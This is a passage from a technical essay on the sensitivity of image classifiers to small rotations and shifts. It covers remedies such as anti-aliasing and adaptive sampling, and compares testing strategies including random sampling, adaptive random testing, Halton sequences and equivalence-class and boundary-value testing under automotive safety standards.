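The protection is incomplete because later layers can recreate fine detail. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single response of 1 in a row of zeros. After blurring and subsampling, the kept values are 0 4 4 0 for one position of the response and 1 6 1 0 for the next. Both add up to 8. Suppose the next layer subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero, as the activation function ReLU does. The first row becomes all zeros, but the second keeps a 1, so the sums differ again. (Their printed table leaves the 6 as it is, but the conclusion is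 the same.)

Azulay and Weiss also tested Zhang's networks. A one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 percent of the time for small photographs on a black canvas.

### Choosing which values to keep

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, change the subsampling itself. A network that keeps every second row and column can keep the even or odd rows and the even or odd columns, which gives four possible versions. Ordinary networks always keep the same one. Their adaptive sampling calculates all four and keeps the one with the largest sum of squares. In the cat's ear example, it would keep the odd positions after a one-pixel shift, so the response would survive.

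ReLU can't undo this protection, because a whole-pixel shift changes only the positions of the kept values. The guarantee doesn't extend to half-pixel shifts, which create new values, so the old ones may not match any of the four versions.

*Alias-Free ViT*, from October 2025, extends the protection to fractional shifts. It filters out fine detail before each subsampling step. It also applies each activation function to an enlarged feature map, then filters the result before shrinking it. The usual attention operation, which lets patches exchange information, depends on where the patch boundaries fall, so the model uses a version whose output shifts with the image.

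The table compares how often a picture and a shifted copy, or two shifted copies, got the same label.

| Change to the network | Test | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, five pixels wide | CIFAR-10, wrap-around shifts | 88.1% | 96.3% |
| Blur, five pixels wide | ImageNet, wrap-around shifts | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | ImageNet, wrap-around shifts | 80.4% | 100% |
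| Adaptive sampling | CIFAR-10, shifts with black borders | 90.8% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive sampling | ImageNet, half-pixel wrap-around shifts | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free transformer | ImageNet, half-pixel wrap-around shifts | 89.8% | 99.4% |

On the half-pixel grid described earlier, grid accuracy rose from 52.9 to 69.5 percent for the smaller transformer and from 71.3 to 81.1 percent for the larger one. The main drawback is the extra computation, as training the larger model took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same machine.

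### Pooling changes

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (April 2026) addresses a different weakness. The final layers of VGG-16, an older network, give each position in a feature map its own weights, so the scores depend on where a feature lies. The paper adds layers that average the feature maps over all positions, either throughout the network or only at the end.

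Shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction lowered the original network's ImageNet accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. Averaging throughout the network reduced the loss to 5 points, and averaging at the end reduced it to 6. The abstract gives the 5-point loss alongside an accuracy of 66.4 percent, but the two figures come from different versions of the network. The version that lost 5 points had a mean accuracy of 63.6 percent, about the same as the original.

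### From wrap-around shifts to a moving camera

A guarantee for wrap-around shifts doesn't cover the new content that enters at the edge when a camera turns slightly. On CIFAR-10 pictures shifted with black borders, adaptive sampling removed slightly less than half of the label changes, lowering the share of affected pictures from 9.2 to 4.9 percent. The same design never changed its label under wrap-around shifts, so the remaining changes must come from the borders.

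The 11 percent failure rate reported earlier for realistic one-pixel shifts comes from the network in *Alias-Free Convnets*, which was built to withstand wrap-around shifts. The rate measures changes in the network's internal representation, not in its labels. Shifman and Weiss used the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and counted a change if any one-pixel shift led to a different match. The label changed for only 2.7 percent of pictures. For DINOv2, the match changed for 38 percent of pictures and the label for 6.5 percent. A system that uses the representation to search for similar pictures would therefore be affected by these shifts far more often than one that only needs the label.

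Their own remedy requires no retraining. A simple fixed rule scores every possible 140-pixel square in a 224-pixel picture, and the network sees only the square with the highest score. After a small shift, the same square usually wins again, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. If the winning square is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that every one-pixel shift leads to the same choice is at least

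((n − k − 1) / (n − k + 3))² = (83 / 87)² = 0.91

where n is the width of the picture and k the width of the square. With DINOv2, the share of pictures whose label could change fell from 6.5 to 1.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts. It gives no guarantee for rotations, which change the pixel values inside every square.

### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

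The simplest way to address rotations and shifts together in training is to rotate and shift each training picture at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a stricter method, in which they drew ten random transformations of each picture and trained the network only on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower.

They combined it with voting, which happens after training. The classifier labels several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 percent of the width, and returns the most common label.

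| Grid accuracy (percent) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26 | 3 | 31 |
| Random transformations in training | 96 | 59 | 33 |
| Worst of ten in training | 97 | 69 | 53 |
| Standard training with voting | 19 | 8 | 40 |
| Best combination of worst of ten and voting | 98 | 82 | 56 |

On ImageNet, training on randomly transformed pictures barely improved grid accuracy and lowered accuracy on the original pictures from 76 to 66 percent. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture raised grid accuracy by 21 points without that loss. Neither method makes the network insensitive to movement in general. When Azulay and Weiss trained networks on shrunken and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, the labels became more stable mainly for pictures of the sizes used in training.

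Voting works well if most settings near the tested one are correct. If the classifier votes over 11 copies, and 10 percent of the settings they are drawn from are failing points, the chance that wrong labels win a majority is about 0.03 percent. But if 60 percent of those settings fail, all with the same wrong label, voting raises the chance of an error from 60 to 75 percent.

Voting alone may have lowered grid accuracy on MNIST because a digit already rotated by 30 degrees produces copies rotated by up to 45 degrees, where the network is likely to do worse. A tester evaluating a voting classifier should use the same list of transformations for every input. Otherwise the label at a grid point can change between runs, and a failure caused by the random choice of transformations can look like an isolated failing point.

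### Whether remedies change where the failures lie

None of these studies measures whether a remedy changes where a picture's failing points lie as well as how many there are. The pooling study comes closest. Without the added averaging, VGG-16 lost accuracy on MNIST digits as they moved away from the centre. With averaging throughout the network, most of that loss disappeared, but faint vertical bands remained at regular intervals in the accuracy map. In a simpler network, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size, for pooling sizes of 2, 3 and 4 pixels. The remedy therefore changed where accuracy was lost, but these maps average over many digits, so they don't show the failing points of any single digit.

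Zhang's maps show that blurring makes the regular dots fainter, but they measure differences between features, not wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues charted failing angles for more than one model but did not count the separate stretches of failing angles. Voting should in theory remove isolated failures and leave large blocks of failures in place or even extend them, but nobody appears to have published the maps that would confirm this.

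A tester could compare the failing points with randomly placed points both before and after applying a remedy. The share of isolated points alone would be misleading, because it rises as the failure rate falls, even if the failures are randomly placed both times.

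## Sampling at random or at regular spacing instead of testing every point

Testing every point on the grid that Engstrom and colleagues used takes 775 tests for each picture, and a grid fine enough for a 299-pixel picture takes nearly 380,000. Many testers would rather try a few dozen settings and draw a conclusion about the rest. They can pick the settings at random or space them evenly, and scattered failures affect the two methods differently.

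### The chance of hitting a failure

Suppose that a share p of one picture's settings are failing points, and that the tester draws settings at random, each independently of the others. A single draw gives a correct label with probability 1 − p, so n draws all give correct labels with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hitting at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 percent of settings fail, 13 random draws give a 94.5 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and 14 give a 95.6 percent chance. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, use the same formula and add that finding the first failure takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the failure rate. The average here is 5 draws, but about one tester in nine would still have found no failures after ten.

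The opposite extreme is a single failing point among 775. Independent draws can land on the same point twice, so a 95 percent chance of hitting the failing point takes 2,321 draws, about three times the size of the grid. If the tester never repeats a point, the chance after n draws is n/775, which reaches 95 percent at 737 draws. Only 38 points then remain, so it makes sense to test those too.

The table gives the figures for independent draws.

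| Failing points out of 775 | Failure rate | Chance of a hit in 10 draws | Chance of a hit in 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 1% | 12% | 2,321 |
| 8 | 1% | 10% | 65% | 289 |
| 39 | 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 155 | 20% | 89% | almost 100% | 14 |

### What a run of correct labels shows

In practice the tester doesn't know p and has to work backwards from the results. If all n draws gave correct labels, a large p is implausible, because a failure would probably have turned up. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit on the failure rate is

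1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen. Ten correct labels leave room for a failure rate of 26 percent. A hundred bring the limit down to 3 percent, and it takes 299 to get below 1 percent. One failure in 300 draws would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The 5 percent describes how often the method misleads, not the probability that this picture exceeds the limit. Suppose a collection consists of 1,000 pictures that each fail at 3 percent of settings, just over the limit for 100 draws. About 48 of them would get through 100 draws without a failure, and all 48 would exceed the limit.

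Unlike grid points, random draws can land anywhere in the parameter space, so the limit applies to the whole space and not only to the points on a grid.

### Blocks, strips and scattered points on the same budget

These formulas don't depend on where the failures lie, because each random draw has the same chance p of hitting one whether the failing points form a block or are scattered singly. With evenly spaced tests, the chance of finding a failure does depend on how the failing points are arranged.

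Take a grid of 31 angles by 31 horizontal shifts, or 961 points, of which 25 fail. The tester can afford 49 tests and uses every fifth angle and every fifth shift, starting from the edge. This gives a regular subgrid of 7 by 7 points. If the 25 failures form a 5 by 5 block, the subgrid must hit it, because any five neighbouring rows include a tested row and any five neighbouring columns include a tested column. (Starting from the fifth row and column instead would do the same job with 36 tests.)

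If the 25 failing points are scattered at random, the chance that all of them miss the 49 tested points is

912/961 × 911/960 × … × 888/937 = 0.27

so the subgrid finds a failure about 73 percent of the time. Drawing 49 different points at random also gives 73 percent, for the block and the scattered points alike.

The subgrid can do much worse than that.

| Arrangement of the 25 failing points | Regular subgrid, 49 points | Random draws, 49 points |
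|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 block | 100% | 73% |
| Scattered at random | 73% | 73% |
| Unbroken row | 23% | 73% |
| Unbroken diagonal line | 22% | 73% |
| 5 by 5 pattern with five steps between points | 7% | 73% |

Each figure assumes that the arrangement is equally likely to lie anywhere it fits. The grid misses a row of failures whenever the row falls between two tested rows, which happens for 24 of the 31 rows. Diagonal lines matter because, as explained earlier, a shift can partly undo a rotation. Aliasing can produce the last arrangement, in which failures occur at regular intervals. If subsampling makes a classifier fail at odd shifts and succeed at even ones, a grid that starts at zero and steps by two pixels finds no failures. Five random whole-pixel shifts would find at least one 97 percent of the time.

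When a fixed subgrid misses a failure, running it again misses it again, whereas a fresh random sample gets a fresh chance.

If every placement of the 25 failing points is equally likely, any 49 different points have the same 73 percent chance of including a failure. This holds even if the tester chooses each point after seeing the earlier results, because correct labels at some points don't help predict which of the others fail. A method can beat random draws only if the failures have some structure and the tester guesses it correctly.

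### Adaptive random testing

Software testers have mostly guessed that failures cluster, in which case the next test should lie far from the inputs that have already passed. Adaptive random testing is a family of methods built on this idea. The original version works as follows:

1. Draw the first setting at random and test it.
2. Draw ten candidate settings at random, without testing them.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest setting already tested.
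4. Test the candidate for which this distance is largest and discard the other nine.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails or the budget runs out.

Suppose a classifier has given correct labels at −18 and 12 degrees, and the only three candidates are −15, 0 and 27 degrees. Their distances to the nearest tested angle are 3, 12 and 15 degrees, so the method tests 27 degrees. Distances that combine angles and shifts need a common unit, as before. Huang and colleagues note in their survey that drawing more than ten candidates brings little improvement.

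The guess often helps with conventional programs. The survey lists twelve numerical programs on which the method needed between 1 and 52 percent fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. But Chen and colleagues describe spreading tests evenly as useful mainly for failures that do not follow a point pattern. The *Toward Cost-effective* simulations show how much the pattern matters.

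In those simulations, Huang, Cui and colleagues placed artificial failures in a space with one or more settings, each running from 0 to 1. The failures formed a single block, a single strip, or 25 small, separate blocks of equal size to represent the point pattern. They varied the failure rate, p, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent and ran each case 3,000 times. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, divided by 1/p, the average number random testing needs. A value below 1 means the adaptive method needed fewer tests than random testing.

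| Failure pattern | One setting | Two settings | Three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.55–0.57 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.69–0.85 |
| One strip | same as a block | 0.92–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |
| 25 small blocks | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.99–1.12 |

With one block and two settings, the method saves about a third of the tests. With 25 small blocks it saves almost nothing, and with three settings, the number that matters for rotations and shifts, it is usually slightly worse than drawing at random. Small differences from 1 mean little, because random testing itself came out between 0.96 and 1.04 in the same point-pattern simulations. (Three of the seven results for two settings are identical to four decimal places in the strip and point tables, which looks like a copying error. The other four point-pattern results run from 0.96 to 1.00.)

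The paper's own contribution is to speed up the method by finding the nearest tested setting approximately. In 42 point-pattern simulations with one to ten settings, the faster version never beat random testing by a statistically significant margin. It did significantly worse in 21, nearly all with four or more settings.

Even these results may overstate how well the method finds isolated failures. With three settings and a failure rate of 0.1 percent, each of the 25 blocks covers 3.4 percent of each setting's range. For the ranges that Engstrom and colleagues allowed for CIFAR-10, that is about 2 degrees by 0.2 pixels by 0.2 pixels. A failure half a degree wide would be even easier to miss.

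The method does poorly with many settings partly because it tests too many points near the edges of the space. No tests lie beyond the boundary, so candidates close to it tend to be far from everything already tested. This might help with rotated pictures, since failures are often more common at large angles. I expect the method to find some first failures sooner for that reason alone, though nobody appears to have tried it on a classifier with rotations and shifts.

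Because of this bias, the upper limit of 3/n also doesn't apply. It assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but each adaptive test depends on all the earlier ones. So 300 adaptive tests without a failure don't justify the claim that fewer than 1 percent of settings fail.

The assumption that failures cluster has carried over from conventional programs to neural networks. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) cites the observation by Chan and colleagues that failing inputs often lie close together, and uses it to justify looking for many different kinds of mistake, such as reading a 7 as a 1. That is sensible for choosing among different pictures, but it doesn't establish that failures cluster among the rotations and shifts of one picture.

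### Low-discrepancy sequences

Low-discrepancy sequences spread tests evenly with much less calculation. The discrepancy of a set of tests measures how unevenly they fill the space. It is the largest difference, over the regions examined, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If a region covers 20 percent of the space and holds 26 of 100 tests, the difference for that region is 0.06.

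The simplest of these sequences comes from reversing digits. Write 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, reverse the digits, and put them after the point. The number 1 becomes 0.1, which is 1/2 in binary. The number 2 is 10, which becomes 0.01, or 1/4, and 3 is 11, which becomes 0.11, or 3/4. The next four values are 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8. Each new value falls into one of the widest remaining gaps. The Halton sequence, one of several that Huang and colleagues describe, extends this to more settings by using a different prime base for each, such as 2 for the angle, 3 for the horizontal shift and 5 for the vertical shift. With the CIFAR-10 ranges, the first two tests would be

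- 0 degrees, −1 pixel and −1.8 pixels
- −15 degrees, 1 pixel and −0.6 pixels

A tester can stop a Halton sequence at any time or extend it later, while a regular grid has to be planned in advance. The sequence also tests many more values of each setting. Its first 775 points use 775 different angles, compared with 31 in the 775-point grid, so they are far less likely to miss a narrow failure that depends on the angle alone.

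As explained above, the binary sequence can't do better than random draws when failures are scattered at random over a grid, and it can do worse when they occur at regular intervals. For example, if the sequence covers horizontal shifts from −8 to 8 pixels, its first seven values are 0, −4, 4, −6, 2, −2 and 6. All are even, so a classifier that fails only at odd shifts passes all seven tests.

Adding the same random amount to every value, and wrapping any that fall outside the range around to the other end, removes the dependence on a fixed starting point. In this example, however, the seven values stay two pixels apart, so after rounding to whole pixels they are all even or all odd, and the chance of finding a failure is one half. Seven independent draws would have a 99 percent chance of finding one.

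### Ten random draws compared with 775 grid points

Engstrom and colleagues compared random sampling with the full grid on the same standard networks. For the random test, they drew ten combinations of rotation and shift for each picture and counted the picture as correct only if the network labelled all ten correctly.

| Accuracy (percent) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
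| One random draw | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| All of ten random draws | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| All 775 grid points | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Share of the grid's accuracy loss found by ten draws | 35 | 81 | 63 |

The last row compares the two drops in accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 26.0 points with ten draws and by 73.3 points on the grid, so the first drop was 35 percent of the second.

Ten random draws take about 1/78 as much work as testing every grid point. They do well on CIFAR-10, where they found far more failures than the gradient search described earlier. On MNIST, though, at least 47 percent of the digits passed all ten draws but failed somewhere on the grid.

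The difference comes from how much of the parameter space each picture fails over. The earlier estimates were that a CIFAR-10 picture that fails somewhere on the grid fails over more than a third of the space on average, and such an MNIST digit over only about 7 percent. Ten draws miss all of a picture's failures about 1 percent of the time at a failure rate of 35 percent, and 48 percent of the time at 7 percent.

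Averages of this kind still can't reproduce the measured figures. If every MNIST digit failed at the same rate, the chance of passing ten draws would be 0.942¹⁰, or 55 percent. The same calculation gives 0.7 percent for CIFAR-10 and 1 percent for ImageNet. The measured values are all higher, at 73 percent for MNIST, 20 percent for CIFAR-10 and 48 percent for ImageNet, which has the largest gap.

More pictures pass ten random draws than the average failure rate would predict, because some pictures fail much more often than others. Suppose half the pictures never fail and the other half fail at 20 percent of settings, for an average failure rate of 10 percent. If every picture failed at 10 percent of settings, 0.9¹⁰ or 35 percent would pass ten draws. With the uneven split, all of the first half and 11 percent of the second half pass, which makes 55 percent overall. Further draws find failures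 only in the second half, mostly in pictures that have already failed once and so are already known to be fragile.

On ImageNet, 31 percent of pictures were classified correctly at every grid point, which explains much, but not all, of the gap. If the remaining pictures all had the same failure rate, that rate would be 53 percent, and almost none of them would be classified correctly in all ten draws. Yet about 16 percent of all pictures were correct in all ten draws and failed somewhere on the grid. These pictures must fail much less often than the others.

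A random sample is less informative when the classifier is better. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks trained with randomly rotated and shifted pictures. On CIFAR-10, ten draws found 32 percent of the grid's accuracy loss, down from 81 percent before. The share fell from 63 to 46 percent on ImageNet and from 35 to 32 percent on MNIST. Training had removed many of the common failures, and ten draws were less likely to find the rare ones that remained. A tester who keeps using ten draws as the classifier improves will therefore tend to overstate the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network's accuracy was 60 points higher when measured with ten draws and 56 points higher on the grid. Its final accuracy was 80 percent with ten draws and 59 percent on the grid.

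### How an average hides rare failures

Pooling the draws from many pictures gives a tight limit on the average failure rate but very little information about any one picture. For example, a tester might draw ten settings for each of 1,000 pictures, of which 990 never fail and 10 fail at 1 percent of their settings. Only 100 of the 10,000 draws involve a picture that can fail, and the chance that all 100 miss the failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent.

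In that case the tester can correctly report that the average failure rate is below 0.03 percent, but the ten draws for each picture only support a limit of 26 percent on that picture's own rate. A reader could easily take the smaller number to mean that no picture in the set has a failure rate as high as 1 percent.

Some testing papers use a measure that counts pictures instead of failures. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) reports the share of starting images for which testing found at least one changed prediction. A picture with one failing setting counts as much as one with 300. The measure also depends heavily on the number of tests. The MNIST results of Engstrom and colleagues, which count wrong labels, would give 27 percent with ten draws and 74 percent on the grid, for the same network and the same digits. The 2026 paper also divides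 the total testing time by the number of failures found. That figure improves when a method returns to a fragile picture, where failures are quick to find, and worsens when it spends time searching for a single failure in a robust one.

Setting a limit for each picture requires sampling each picture separately. A limit below 1 percent takes 299 draws, all classified correctly, or 299,000 tests for 1,000 pictures. At the 5.9 milliseconds per image that Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19, this would take about half an hour. But some of the 1,000 limits will probably be wrong, since each has a 5 percent risk of error. To have 95 percent confidence in all of them at once, the tester can divide the 5 percent by 1,000, which raises the number of draws per picture to 986, more than the 775 points in the grid.

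### Which angles and shifts the limit covers

Any limit on the failure rate applies only to the distribution from which the settings were drawn. The cat picture at the beginning was misclassified over a range of angles about 0.45 degrees wide, near 1 degree. If the tester draws angles uniformly at random between −30 and 30 degrees, that failure covers 0.75 percent of the range, and a 95 percent chance of finding it takes 398 draws. Drawing between −2 and 2 degrees instead raises the share to 11 percent and reduces the number of draws to 26.

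Tests that support a low limit on the failure rate over one range may support only a much higher limit over another. Suppose that 299 draws between −30 and 30 degrees all give correct labels, so the failure rate over that range is below 1 percent. Failures could still cover almost 0.6 of the 60 degrees, and they could all lie between −2 and 2 degrees, where they would fill almost 15 percent of the range. For a camera that never tilts by more than 2 degrees, the same 299 tests therefore support a limit of only 15 percent. The tester should draw angles and shifts as they occur in use, if measurements exist, and should report the distribution used along with the limit.

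The formula also applies only if the tester draws a new sample after retraining. If a tester finds failures, retrains the classifier on those settings and runs the same settings again, a clean result shows only that the training worked on them.

The limit never reaches zero, however many draws are classified correctly. A failure 0.001 degrees wide takes up 1/60,000 of the range from −30 to 30 degrees. Finding it with 95 percent probability would take about 180,000 random draws, and 100,000 correct draws would not rule it out.

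## Using equivalence classes and boundary values

Random sampling doesn't use what a tester knows about the settings. The traditional alternative is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, test one member of each, and add boundary values, which are inputs at or next to the edges of the classes. A few dozen tests can cover the whole parameter space this way, but their results extend to the untested settings only if all members of a class behave the same way.

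### Choosing representatives and edges

A grid of angles from −7 to 7 degrees and horizontal shifts from −7 to 7 pixels, in steps of one degree and one pixel, has 15 × 15 = 225 points. A tester can divide each setting into three ranges, −7 to −3, −2 to 2, and 3 to 7, and combine them into nine classes of 25 points each. Wong (2012), in *Requirements-based Test Generation for Functional Testing*, divides two numerical inputs in the same way.

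The obvious representative of a class is its middle, such as −5 degrees with no shift. One test per class is enough, according to *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, guidance from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, because the software treats all values in a class alike.

For the boundary values, the tester tries the lowest and highest angle of each class at the middle shift, and the lowest and highest shift at the middle angle. This adds four tests per class and brings the total to 45, one fifth of the grid.

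### What the vehicle standards recommend

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, grades components by how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, run from A (lowest) to D (highest). Part 6 of the standard lists four ways to derive tests for a software unit: analysing the requirements, forming equivalence classes, analysing boundary values, and guessing where errors are likely.

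Each method in such a list is rated at each level as highly recommended, recommended, or having no recommendation either way, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. Equivalence classes are recommended at level A and, as the automotive software company Embitel notes, highly recommended from B to D. Boundary values have the same ratings. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) calls equivalence classes mandatory at the high levels, which is stronger than the standard's own wording.

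Salay and colleagues judge that boundary-value analysis applies to neural networks without change, because it uses only a program's inputs and outputs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that all four methods apply unchanged, provided there is at least a partial specification, a rule that every correct output must obey. One of its examples is that moving an image's contents one pixel to the right must not change whether a classifier finds a pedestrian. A grid evaluation tests this kind of rule for many movements at once.

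A tester can apply these methods to a network, but what the results show about untested settings depends on how the network behaves between the tests, and the methods guarantee nothing about that. The 2018 paper also suggests using convolutional networks when the specification requires insensitivity to shifts, although subsampling breaks that property, as explained earlier.

The same paper concludes that every failure in the test set is serious at every level. ISO 26262 accepts a very low rate of random hardware faults, but developers can correct any software error they know about. By this reasoning, a team can't dismiss one isolated wrong label among 775 as an acceptable error rate of 0.13 percent.

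The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It sets objectives and leaves the methods open, but *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that it requires synthetic edge cases to check how far a model generalises. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the document also assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been turned into targets for the AI component, such as an error rate.

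*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves conventional pre-processing code under ISO 26262. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly assigns equivalence classes and boundary values to the algorithms that process data before and after the model. These methods seem to fit there naturally, because code that crops a camera picture, for example, has real boundaries to test, such as a crop that just touches the border.

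Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1 (2021) divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical, and Part 2 (2023) covers the formal methods, which aim to prove robustness.

### When one test can stand for a class

One representative is enough only if the class is homogeneous, that is, if the program is right on every member or wrong on every member. The term comes from Hamlet and Taylor's *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Goodenough and Gerhart had called the property "reliability" in 1975, and Weyuker and Ostrand had called such a class "revealing" in 1980.

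Hamlet and Taylor show that perfect equivalence classes leave nothing to test, because forming them requires knowing the program's actual output and the correct output for every input. They group the inputs by actual output and again by the output the specification requires, then take the overlaps. Each overlap is homogeneous because all its inputs share the same actual output and the same correct output.

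For the cat picture, the specification requires the label "cat" at every setting. One overlap therefore contains the settings that the classifier correctly labels "cat", and the others contain the settings that it wrongly labels "dog" or anything else. The classifier is correct on this picture exactly when those other overlaps are empty. Unless the tests cover every setting, finding more settings labelled "cat" can't establish that, and a proof is needed.

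A tester can always draw a homogeneous class after finding a failure. For the cat, angles from about 0.8 to 1.25 degrees would form one, but nobody would have chosen that range beforehand. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it lands. *Proportional sampling strategy: a compendium and some insights* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) cites Weyuker and Jeng's observation, made about conventional programs, that it is extremely unusual for every class in a partition to be truly homogeneous.

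### Nine classes, 45 correct labels and nine failures

The 225-point grid shows what can go wrong. Suppose the classifier fails at these nine settings and nowhere else on the grid:

| | Shift −7 to −3 px | Shift −2 to 2 px | Shift 3 to 7 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle −7° to −3° | −6°, −4 px | −4°, 1 px | −6°, 6 px |
| Angle −2° to 2° | −1°, −6 px | 1°, 0 px | 2°, 4 px |
| Angle 3° to 7° | 4°, −3 px | 6°, −1 px | 3°, 6 px |

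Each of the nine classes contains a failing point, so none is homogeneous. Yet all nine representatives and all 36 boundary tests pass. The tester can truthfully report that the tests cover every class and every label was correct, even though the classifier fails at 4 percent of the grid points. In the central class, the cat image is misclassified at 1 degree and zero shift. The tester tried 0 and 2 degrees at that shift, but not 1.

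This arrangement could plausibly arise by chance. If nine failing points are placed on the grid at random, there is a 69 percent chance that the nine representatives miss all of them and a 13 percent chance that the full set of 45 tests does. Testing 45 distinct points chosen at random would do exactly as well, so choosing tests by class and edge has no advantage here.

Testers usually split a class that turns out to be mixed. Splitting the central class at 1 degree would catch this failure, but the next picture may fail at −1 degree, and the new classes would miss that just as easily.

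### Testing the ends of a range that the boundary crosses many times

Boundary values work well when somebody has written down the boundaries. De Luca and colleagues give the example of a firmware function that returns 2 for inputs from 540 to 688, 1 for inputs above 1,344, and 3 for everything else. (I converted the numbers from hexadecimal.) The output changes at three boundaries, so testing both sides of each takes six tests. These would catch errors such as typing "greater than" instead of "at least", or getting one of the three numbers slightly wrong.

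The inputs that return 3 form two separate ranges, so a class need not be a single range, even in a function this small. De Luca and colleagues can find both ranges because their tool derives the conditions from the compiled code.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* gives another written boundary. A dataset may include pedestrians only if other objects hide at most 70 percent of each one, so the tests use 69.9, 70.0 and 70.1 percent.

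A classifier contains no line of code that says "stop recognising cats at 18 degrees". The ends of the tester's range come from the mounting of the camera or from a judgement about what still looks like a cat, and the network has no reason to change its label there. The boundary that matters is the set of angles where the margin crosses zero, and it can cross many times. Take an invented picture whose margin at an angle of t degrees is

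m(t) = 0.4 + cos(60t)

with the cosine also in degrees. A tester who treats −30 to 30 degrees as one class might try −30, −29, 0, 29 and 30 degrees. The margins are 1.4, 0.9, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.4, so all five labels are correct. But the margin drops below zero around 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 degrees, and around the same angles in the other direction. The classifier fails in ten stretches, each about 2.2 degrees wide, which together take up 37 percent of the range.

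If the margin changes continuously and never just touches zero, testing both ends of a range shows only whether the margin crosses zero an even or odd number of times in between. The number is even if both labels are correct, so there could be 0, 2 or 20 crossings, and odd if only one is correct. In the odd case, bisection will locate one crossing, but there could be 19.

The ends of the range are still worth testing, because failures may well be more common at large angles. A test at 30 degrees can reveal a failure, but a correct label there is little evidence that the label at 27 degrees is also correct.

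### Classes a person recognises and classes of identical images

The classes "nearly upright" and "tilted" make a report easy to read, and a tester can relate them to the way a camera is mounted. But nothing in the network corresponds to them, so there is no reason to expect the network to behave the same way throughout each class.

Under nearest-neighbour interpolation, each set of angles that produces an identical image is homogeneous, as long as the classifier always gives the same image the same label. But, as explained earlier, there can be as many as 95,496 such sets for a 224-pixel image rotated by at most 2 degrees either way, and with bilinear interpolation nearly every set would contain a single angle.

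Hamlet and Taylor describe this dilemma. Classes that are easy to list may contain both inputs that the model gets right and inputs that it gets wrong. If the classes are defined so that this can't happen, testing one input from each class amounts to a proof, because each result holds for the whole class.

A tester who knows how the network is built can sometimes find homogeneous classes of a more convenient size. Suppose a network halves its feature maps five times, averages the last ones over all positions, and treats the image as wrapping round at its borders in every layer. Its scores then stay exactly the same when a wrap-around shift increases by 32 pixels horizontally or vertically. A 224-pixel image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 different whole-pixel wrap-around shifts, which fall into 32 × 32 = 1,024 classes of 49 shifts each, so testing one shift from each class covers them all. The members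 of a class are spread across the whole range at 32-pixel intervals, so dividing the shifts into "small" and "large" would not have found these classes. Most networks fill their borders with zeros instead, and real cameras don't wrap pictures round, so in practice the classes would be only approximately homogeneous.

### How to divide a budget between classes

Even mixed classes can be useful for dividing up a random sample. Suppose class i takes up a share wᵢ of the parameter space and has failure rate pᵢ. The overall failure rate is then p = Σ wᵢpᵢ. Under proportional sampling, each class gets a number of tests in proportion to its size, so class i gets nwᵢ of the n tests, and the tester draws them at random within the class. The chance that all n tests miss every failure is

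Π (1 − pᵢ)^(nwᵢ) ≤ (Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ))ⁿ = (1 − p)ⁿ

The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The right-hand side is the chance that n random draws from the whole space all miss the failures. Proportional sampling is therefore at least as likely to find a failure as random testing, wherever the failures lie. According to Chen, Tse and Yu, no other way of dividing the tests guarantees this under the conditions of their model.

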